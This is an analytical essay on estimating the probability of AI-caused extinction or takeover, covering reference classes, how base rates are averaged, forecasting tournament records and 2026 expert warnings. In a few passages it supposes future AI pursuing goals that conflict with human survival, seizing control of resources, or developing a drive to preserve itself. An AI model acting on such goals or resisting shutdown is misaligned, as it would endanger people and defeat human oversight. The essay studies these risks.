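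People tend to call a warning an "alarm" when they think it was mistaken, and to call true warnings something else. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on leaded petrol, which Green and Armstrong list as a false alarm. Their list includes second-hand smoke but not the much better-known warning that smoking kills smokers. Suppose there were 100 serious warnings, of which 40 were true, and experts remember 10% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones as "alarms". They will nominate 4 true warnings and 48 false ones, so the share of warnings that were true will appear to be about 8% instead of 40%.

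A true warning can also look false because people acted on it. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases destroying the ozone layer, and the worst forecasts of skin cancer did not come true. Green and Armstrong count this as a failed forecast, but the forecast was about what would happen if nobody acted. It is also a mistake to credit every harmless outcome to precautions. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing computers that could not handle the new date, and little went wrong. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so some of the fear was probably exaggerated. Such comparisons are the best way to tell prevented disasters from imaginary ones, but they are impossible when everyone takes the same precautions.

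A record of past warnings of human extinction can't include one that came true, because nobody would be alive to count it. *Memetic Judo #1* calls past failures technically valid but weak evidence against the next warning. That seems right, because few of the old prophecies were based on any evidence.

### Grouping warnings by the evidence behind them

A stronger version of the argument groups warnings by how good the case for them was at the time, regardless of what people call them. Warnings with weak evidence and little expert support may usually turn out to be wrong, and Alexander's reply doesn't rule this out. If AI warnings are of that kind, critics have a reason to doubt them.

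To build such a class, a researcher could start with every report on a new hazard that national science academies published between 1950 and 2000. She could add the warnings that newspapers printed in randomly chosen weeks, to include ones with less support. Raters would read each warning with the names and dates removed, and score only what people could have known at the time:

- whether anyone had shown how the harm would come about
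- whether smaller harms of the same kind had already occurred
- how many independent groups had tested the evidence
- what share of the relevant experts agreed.

Other people would then use independent scientific reviews to code the outcomes, as Hansen and Tickner did, with separate codes for undecided cases and for harms that precautions may have prevented. They would also compare each harm's predicted size with its actual size.

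Suppose the researcher finds 20 warnings with strong evidence and wide agreement, of which 8 came true, and 80 weaker ones, of which 4 came true. The rate is 12% for all warnings, but 40% for the strong ones and 5% for the weak ones. With so few strong warnings, the 95% confidence interval for their rate would be wide, from 19% to 64%. Even the lower end is above 12%, so the overall rate would be too low for a well-supported warning.

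Green and Armstrong attribute the failures in their list of 26 warnings to a lack of "scientific forecasting procedures". But by their own account none of the 26 used such procedures, so the list can't show whether using them makes a warning less likely to fail.

The most controversial item would be expert agreement. Armstrong and colleagues reject expert agreement as a form of voting, and cite Tetlock's finding that experts predicted political and economic events no better than novices. The new class would test their view. If they are right, warnings with wide agreement will have come true no more often than the rest. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. The raters could allow for this by recording separately how many experts without a financial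 stake agreed.

AI would probably score fairly high on expert agreement. Many leading AI researchers are warning of catastrophe, though others think those warnings are mistaken. By contrast, when people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, physicists reassured them. The evidence on AI would be harder to score, because the worst forecasts are about systems that nobody has built yet.

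Even a well-made reference class would not give the probability of an AI catastrophe. Most of its warnings would be about limited harms, so a 40% rate would be the chance of some serious harm, not of one that kills 10% of humanity. Comparing the predicted and actual sizes of the harms would help. Some people forecast that the human form of mad cow disease would kill 10 million people by 2010, but suspected deaths never exceeded 28 in a year. If most real dangers turned out to be far smaller than the warnings, even where nobody took precautions, a forecaster should lower her probability of extinction much more than her probability of serious harm.

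## Combining classes that disagree and adjusting the result

Base rates for AI drawn from species, inventions and other classes differ by factors of hundreds. A forecaster can pick one class or combine them. Freitas-Groff combined them in his 2023 report, a good worked example because he published the figures behind each step.

He used five classes to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years.

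| Class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Past inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Current AI systems | 0 | 0.52% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| All classes combined | – | – | 3.75% | 0.032% |

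(For current AI systems, his own table gives a maximum of 0.104%, which repeats his ten-year figure. Fifty years at his highest yearly rate gives 0.52%.)

The species figures come from extinctions after humans and other newcomers arrived, and the invention figures come from Jeffreys's formula. Known extinction threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Freitas-Groff included them because people say AI could also cause extinction, and because any cause of extinction has to kill almost everyone at about the same time.

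The product defects class covers American cars, medicines and meat. Its highest figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and its lowest is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from recalled meat. Anyone using the class has to decide whether a catastrophe is more like a recall or a death. Freitas-Groff considers it one of his least informative classes.

### Weights and zeros

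Freitas-Groff started by weighting estimates equally, but he made estimates that largely repeated one another share a single weight. Without that rule, anyone could increase the influence of the species class by counting extinct genera as well as extinct species. He also gave extra weight to classes he found much more convincing than others. Overall, he gave the most weight to species, less to known threats, and far less to everything else.

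He then calculated two kinds of average. The arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. For the geometric mean, he first converted each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). With weights *w* that sum to 1, the combined odds are

odds = odds₁^*w*₁ × odds₂^*w*₂ × …

and the last step converts these odds back into a probability.

The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose two equally weighted classes give 10% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is 5%, but the geometric mean is about 0.1%. If the lower figure were ten times smaller, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, while the geometric mean would fall by a factor of about three. Estimates from different classes for AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude, so Freitas-Groff's combined arithmetic mean is more than 100 times his geometric mean.

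A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest figure in its class, and treated figures of 100% in the equivalent way. In the class of current AI systems, nine of his twelve extrapolations gave a yearly chance of zero, and he replaced each with 0.0023%. The geometric mean for that class is higher than the arithmetic mean because he left the zeros in the latter.

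Very small numbers cause the same trouble as zeros. For one of the known threats, a collapse of the vacuum of space that would destroy everything, Freitas-Groff lists an upper limit of 1 in 10^660 per year. If all 16 yearly estimates in the class had equal weight, keeping that figure would give a geometric mean of about 1 in 10^48. His summary table records that figure as zero, and replacing it with the next-lowest one gives a mean of about 1 in 50 million. A speculative physics calculation with no bearing on AI could thus change the result by a factor of 10^40.

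### Which average to use

Freitas-Groff uses the geometric mean of the odds, following Jaime Sevilla, who recommended it in 2021 for pooling forecasts. One advantage is that if new evidence doubles the odds in every class, the combined odds also double, which is not true of the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

The right average depends on what the weights mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI belongs with the class whose rate is 10%. Her overall probability must then be at least 5%, whatever the other class's rate is, and reporting a geometric mean of 0.1% would contradict her beliefs. The arithmetic mean is the better choice here, and most disagreements about AI seem to be of this kind, because people are unsure which process AI resembles. The geometric mean makes more sense for pooling several people's estimates of the same thing, when nobody expects one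 of them to be exactly right.

One weakness of the arithmetic mean is that a high rate has a large effect even with a small weight. Freitas-Groff kept some classes that he found uninformative because he expected other readers to value them. This is harmless if their rates are low, but giving such a class a weight of 5% would add three percentage points to the total if its rate were 60%.

### How far the total moves

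Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how the classes are combined and interpreted. Some individual estimates fall outside that range. The classes measure risk over the first 50 years of superhuman AI, a period that ends in 2070 only if such AI arrived in about 2020.

The table below recalculates the combined average from the five class means, using different weights.

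| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% species, 35% known threats, 5% each for the rest | 3.7% | 0.038% |
| 50% known threats, 35% species, 5% each for the rest | 2.7% | 0.013% |
| 20% for every class | 2.6% | 0.087% |
| 50% inventions, 12.5% each for the rest | 3.1% | 0.32% |
| No known threats, 25% each for the rest | 3.2% | 0.34% |

The weights in the top row follow Freitas-Groff's ranking of the classes and come close to his own averages. Across the five rows, the arithmetic mean changes by a factor of only 1.4, while the geometric mean changes by a factor of more than 25. Most of that change comes from the weight on known threats, whose very low rates pull the geometric mean down.

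The arithmetic mean looks stable partly because three of the classes have means between 2% and 7% and together get much of the weight in every row. A forecaster who put 90% of the weight on known threats and 10% on species would get 0.67%.

### AI's share of resources

Freitas-Groff separately estimated the share of resources available to humans that AI will control. For this estimate, he added social organisations, meaning governments and companies, as a reference class. They are arguably the only existing superhuman intelligences, because they combine the thinking of many people.

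| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Almost 0 | 50% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Social organisations | 4.7% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Current AI, projected share of the economy | 34% | 69% | 30.5% | 56% |
| Inventions that might transform the world | 1.3% | 18% | 14% | 9.2% |
| All classes combined | – | – | 16% | 26% |

His overall range is 5% to 60%. The mean of 30.5% for AI's share of the economy must be an error, because a mean can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

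The geometric mean for social organisations is higher than the arithmetic mean because of one extreme figure. Before adjusting for time, Freitas-Groff had seven estimates of the share that organisations control, including the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state. That figure is equivalent to odds of 999 to 1, which have a large effect on a geometric mean. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 60% for all seven estimates and 34% without the citizenship figure. The citizenship figure deserves little influence because a state doesn't control everything its citizens have.

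Freitas-Groff was surprised that takeover looked so much more likely than extinction. He attributes the gap to the fact that humans and their organisations have captured a vast share of the world's resources, and inventions have transformed society many times, but none has wiped out humanity. The combined figure of 16% to 26% is a poor estimate of the chance of an AI takeover because it mixes shares of resources with the chance that an invention changes the world and, as with the species figures, a share of resources is not a probability of losing control. The figure does suggest that AI could come to do a large part of the world's work.

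### Reference class tennis

Freitas-Groff agrees with critics of reference class tennis that historical classes are consistent with a wide range of probabilities. But his results also show which classes each answer requires. Estimates of extinction risk in the single digits or low teens, in percent, are easy to support. A forecaster who puts the risk well above that has to rely almost entirely on what humans did to large animals, while one who considers it negligible has to put nearly all the weight on asteroids and similar threats.

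This is a real benefit, but the spread of his results reflects the classes that one careful person thought of, not a sample of all plausible classes. His table has no row for conquests or for past false alarms, and adding either would change the spread.

In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman suggested looking at several classes. If they roughly agree, the forecaster probably has a good estimate, and if they don't, she needs to think more. He said this was probably what Flyvbjerg, whom he considered the real expert, would advise. Agreement is reassuring only when the classes rest on separate evidence. Many of Freitas-Groff's species estimates use the same human-caused extinctions, so they would tend to agree even if those extinctions were a poor guide to AI.

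A forecaster can start the extra thinking with the largest gap between the classes for AI. The mean for species is more than 1,000 times the mean for known threats. Freitas-Groff's explanation is that killing every human is hard to do by accident and much easier for something that pursues goals. An AI system with a reason to respond might do so when people move into shelters, but an asteroid would not. So the choice between these classes depends heavily on whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own that conflict with human survival, and the forecaster can look for evidence about that directly.

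*Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) gives an example of how a model of the causes can replace a search for the perfect class. Manheim, a superforecaster, wanted to predict Tesla's share price in six months. The price was $1,800, but for 90% of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000, so past prices were a bad class. Other car makers were no better. He looked instead at the prices of options, which depend on how far traders expect a share to move. He recalls that on questions of this kind he easily beat superforecasters who had built models from historical prices. Market prices can't be used in this way to forecast human extinction, because no trader would survive to collect on a correct bet.

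### Hanson and Yudkowsky on causes

Manheim also guessed which classes two well-known opponents would choose for AI. He thought Robin Hanson would pick supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky would pick the evolution of intelligence, greatly sped up. AI companies have since attracted enormous investment, so AI would no longer belong to the class Manheim assigned to Hanson.

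Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008, in a series of blog posts on whether one AI system could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson reasoned from the history of innovation and growth. He argued that most progress had come from many small advances across many organisations, and that even the great accelerations, such as farming and industry, had not let one small group take over.

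Yudkowsky thought these cases resembled AI only on the surface. In his view, a forecaster can extrapolate from past cases when the same causal process will produce the next one, as when a student uses earlier essays to predict how late the next one will be. Farming and industry changed what people could do, but human brains stayed much the same. An AI that redesigned itself would change the designer, so he wanted a causal model of self-redesign.

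Hanson replied that abstract theories about hidden causes are easy to invent. He preferred concepts that had already proved useful in familiar cases, because nobody can check a new theory against an event that has not happened.

Yudkowsky is right that a class is informative because its members share a generating process, and two past transitions in growth are too few to show that one caused by AI would be similar. Hanson is also right that identifying a difference does not show how large its effect will be. The dispute has lasted partly because Yudkowsky's untested causal model and Hanson's loosely matching class are both weak evidence, and each man could point to the weakness in the other's.

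Sometimes a causal model is strong enough to settle the question. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set off a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen that would spread through the whole atmosphere. There had been no earlier atomic explosions to use as a reference class. Physicists calculated how much energy such a reaction would release and how quickly the hot gas would lose energy as radiation. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that the losses always exceeded the gains, so the reaction could not spread.

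Calculations can also go wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6 because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The atmosphere calculation was more secure, since it left a margin and relied on well-understood physics. Even so, a forecaster should always allow for a mistake in the theory, and nobody has a comparably secure theory of how people might lose control of AI.

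### Adjusting the base rate

In a later post, Yudkowsky called the outside view a "conversation-halter", objecting to people who choose a class, announce what it implies, and dismiss every argument about AI itself as an inside view. Such a person can also dismiss any doubts about the class, since supporters of reference classes often point out that good base rates can feel wrong.

Freitas-Groff answers that a base rate should start the conversation. The forecaster can then adjust it for other evidence, using odds:

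new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI will cause extinction / probability of the evidence if it won't).

Suppose she learns something about AI systems that she thinks is five times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. This evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5. If she started from the arithmetic mean of 3.75%, her probability rises to 16%. If she started from the geometric mean of 0.032%, it rises to only 0.16%. To reach 50%, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 26 if she started from the arithmetic mean, and about 3,100 if she started from the geometric mean. Her choice of average can therefore affect her estimate more than anything she is likely to learn about AI.

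She also has to avoid counting the same argument twice. If she gave the species class extra weight because AI systems may pursue goals, she shouldn't raise the result again for the same reason.

Flyvbjerg's rule for building projects is to adjust a class's figure only on the basis of data. Applied to AI, this rule would forbid nearly every adjustment. It makes sense for a tram, because the class contains dozens of trams and planners have a long record of unjustified optimism. For AI, the starting figure is largely a product of judgment, including judgments about how much weight to give each class. Refusing to adjust it would mean accepting those judgments while excluding any that might correct them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the base rate, each adjustment and the reason for it, so that readers can reject one adjustment without rejecting the whole estimate.

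### Kokotajlo's case against the term "outside view"

One problem in these arguments is that people mean different things by "outside view". In 2019 Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, he argued that people should stop using the term.

He noticed people using the term "outside view" for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to expert surveys, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. His lists of things people called outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive.

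Kokotajlo's main worry was that people trust methods with little evidence behind them because reference classes have a good reputation. Using similar past cases and lowering a probability because the event sounds weird can go by the same name, but experiments on forecasting support only the first. He also criticised the habit of making an outside estimate and an inside estimate and then blending them with intuitive weights, which he said was not what Tetlock had advised.

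He proposed naming the method used, such as "reference class", "analogy", "trend extrapolation" or "wild guess". Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, and predicted that people would start calling everything a reference class. He suggested that a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. One reader answered that this is a matter of degree, since even a person who predicts this year from the previous ten assumes that nothing important has changed.

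A critical review of Kokotajlo's post defended the term "outside view" as a useful reminder to step back from a problem. The reviewer thought Kokotajlo should have asked people to explain what they meant by the term instead of banning it. Another reader kept using both "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal sensible but stood by his own. Under either proposal, someone who hears that "the outside view" puts AI risk near zero should ask which reference class that is, how many cases it has, and why AI belongs in it.

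### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

We can check forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do, but not yet forecasts of AI catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

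By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI achievements that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
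| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the specialists'. But the outcomes shared a cause, since language models improved faster than people expected, so it is fairer to treat them as closer to a single surprise. Each outcome was between two and four times as probable on the specialists' figures as on the superforecasters'.

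The results show that general forecasting skill was not enough to prevent the error. They can't show whether reliance on past rates caused it, because the check did not separate participants by method. Forecasters also did not always underestimate technology. The same people greatly overestimated how fast green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air would advance, and the specialists were further off on these questions. The specialists' median forecast for carbon capture in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount.

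Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who judged the formulas by their overall record would also have trusted them on AI, where assuming no change was very inaccurate.

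Extending a trend is safer than assuming no change, but trends can break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examine, for the evaluation group METR, data on 13 of OpenAI's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who extended the earlier trend in January would have badly underestimated the year's improvement.

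The size of the change is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the lines, and two broader indexes of AI ability show no matching break. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

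Broader measures had already sped up before then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem before answering. A forecaster can apply the same held-out test to a reference class. It works here because new data on AI's abilities arrive steadily, unlike data on catastrophes.

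### From errors about ability to errors about catastrophe

It would be natural to conclude that people who underestimated AI's abilities have also underestimated its dangers. Whether they have depends on which part of their forecast was wrong. If only highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(such AI exists by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050 given that it exists).

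Suppose a forecaster gives these factors probabilities of 30% and 5%, for a combined probability of 1.5%. After seeing how fast AI has improved, she raises the 30% to 90%, which triples the combined probability to 4.5%. Even certainty that such AI will exist would raise it only to 5%, unless she also changes her mind about how dangerous the AI would be.

Faster progress might raise or lower that second factor. It leaves people less time to develop safeguards and gives dangerous systems more years before 2050 to do harm. But each generation of more capable systems that causes no catastrophe is weak evidence that the next one won't either. We can't tell from benchmark scores which effect is larger.

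The tournament provides a limited check on whether people who make one kind of error also tend to make the other. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the results give no reason to trust either the pessimists or the optimists more. Accuracy may still be relevant, since the questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and the groups differed so little in accuracy that a modest link would have been hard to detect.

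Each forecaster's reasons are a better guide to how she should adjust her estimate. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe near zero because she thought AI would still struggle with school mathematics in 2030 should now raise her estimate considerably. Someone who expected rapid progress but thought developers would notice and stop dangerous behaviour has learned little from AI's results at the mathematics olympiad, and should look instead at how often safeguards fail in tests and in use.

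## Deciding whether the resulting probability can guide policy

Policymakers usually see an estimate of AI risk as a single number, without the reference classes, weights and adjustments behind it. One such number became international news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

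*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the warning, while a senior Pentagon official rejected it. The supporters did not all have the same event in mind. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, saw a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. That would be a takeover, which could leave everyone alive.

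Some critics object to the probability estimates themselves. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls them "a hunch with a percent sign". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is making a wild guess. Hinton's own guess was 10% to 20%. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that staff at AI companies believe what they say, but doubts that they know much about the world outside their field. He adds that nobody has explained convincingly how a superintelligent system with a motive to kill everyone would do it. This is a good objection to a high probability of extinction, but a weaker one to a high probability of catastrophe or takeover.

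### Estimates with different dates and definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, now has two projects on AI risk. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced AIRO two days after Hubinger's post.

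| Forecaster | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | 2036 | Over 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models | September 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2050 | 6% |
| LEAP, median expert | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2050 | 2% |
| 2022 tournament, median AI expert | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, median superforecaster | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

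Extinction by 2036 would also be a catastrophe by 2050, so to be consistent, Hubinger must put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 above 10%, at least five times the LEAP experts' median. The 2022 figures are harder to compare with the others because they cover a rarer event over a longer period.

People often lose these details when they repeat the numbers. Shendruk gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, six years too early. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Hubinger's figure as the risk without proper safeguards, a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post.

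The word "catastrophic" also varies in meaning. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's estimate is far lower, at 0.3% by 2030, but it uses a much stricter definition. The MIT survey counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, as *Prioritizing risks from AI* explains. LEAP counts only events that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

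People still give very different probabilities when they answer the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one compared AI to other software and thought they could turn it off if it misbehaved, while people in the other thought future AI would be more like a species and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, so the survey can't show how common each view is, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is about which reference class AI belongs to.

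### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any estimate of existential risk from AI. They don't object to researchers making these forecasts or companies using them. Their argument starts from the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that restricts the public release of downloadable AI models owes an explanation to the people who would have benefited from them. It can't give one unless the forecaster can justify the estimate behind the restriction.

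One possible way to justify a probability is to base it on past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reference class can be useful without being perfect. Car insurers might get estimates that differ by 20% from two sets of accident records, which is close enough for insurance. Reference classes for political events, such as a Greek exit from the euro, fit less closely, and Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. They think we can learn nothing from extinct animals, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

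A forecaster could also calculate the risk from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Physics allows similar calculations for asteroid impacts. Some researchers have tried to calculate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, the date would not show whether people will lose control of such a system.

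A forecaster without a reference class or a theory has only her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that calling her estimate a subjective probability excuses her from explaining it but does not supply the missing evidence. In the 2022 tournament, after months of trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Their written reasons were mostly stories, including one in which an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold and accidentally wipes out humanity.

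Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these sources don't yield a precise number. But they go too far in saying that we can learn nothing from the historical classes, since past extinctions and conquests at least show that such events can happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think most published estimates are too high. They argue that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but another of their reasons is weaker. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover, so they say an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But if she is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, her overall probability is about 1%. She isn't exaggerating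 if she reports that figure, even though it is 100 times the one she considers most likely.

### How many forecasts would reveal an overestimate

People might still trust a forecaster who can't explain her estimate if she had a good enough record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could show whether she overestimates rare risks.

Suppose forecasters F and G answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F knows and reports every true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each must answer about 100 million questions before F has a 95% chance of the better average score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

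The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. F and G differ only when the true probability *p* is below G's floor, *ε* = 0.01. On each of those questions, F's expected advantage is

*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)).

The average over all questions, including the 99% on which the two agree, is about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, this advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores. The number of questions needed is therefore

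*N* = variance × (1.645 / advantage)²,

where the variance is that of the gap on a single question.

The result depends heavily on the variance. Narayanan and Kapoor gave F and G separate sets of questions, so one of them may do better because her questions had luckier outcomes, and the variance is about 0.5. In most tournaments, people can answer the same questions. If F and G did so, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out.

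| Questions | Average advantage | Variance of the gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets, all probabilities | 0.000025 | 0.5 | 2 billion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 110,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1,100 |

(Narayanan and Kapoor get 100 million instead of 2 billion because they leave out constant factors. The last two figures are slightly low, because the formula assumes a bell curve and only five or six of the rare events would happen. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000 and 1,400.)

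Using the same questions therefore reduces the number of questions needed from billions to roughly 100,000, and using only rare events reduces it to roughly 1,000. For the Brier score, using the same questions reduces the number from a trillion to about 100,000.

Larger errors show up even faster. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who gives 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million. If she does this for 300 independent events, she should expect three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If her forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

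So it is possible to detect overestimates of rare risks, but doing so takes far more than the 38 questions resolved so far from the 2022 tournament. AI models make a proper test more practical. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that they can answer many questions without getting tired, and reports that in July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

Passing such a test still might not show skill at forecasting AI extinction. The test would have to use rare events such as coups, volcanic eruptions and plane crashes. A good forecaster can look up how often similar events happened in those cases, but not for AI extinction. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, someone announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, and nobody should believe her even though she has an excellent record on elections.

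The test would be most useful for finding a forecaster's general habits. Someone who never goes below 1% for coups or eruptions probably won't go below it for AI either, and readers can allow for that. The test would not reveal a mistake specific to AI, such as overrating how much power intelligence brings.

Long deadlines are another obstacle, which the 2022 tournament partly avoided by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked well on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that when there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to repeat the last published median. Forecasts could then converge without becoming more accurate. The same may happen with AIRO, because its four models probably learned from many of the same texts, including earlier forecasts.

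### The case for giving a number anyway

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that people can't avoid judging how likely unique events are, so they should state those judgments clearly. Space experts might call a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 "unlikely", but a space agency would want to know whether they meant 5% or 25%, because it might plan differently in each case. Alexander adds that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. Someone would give heads a 50% chance whether they knew a coin was fair or knew only that it was biased, but not which way.

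Defenders of forecasting also point out that a changing number can be informative even if nobody trusts its exact value. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Forecasters had plenty of relevant evidence in that case, including troops gathering at the border.

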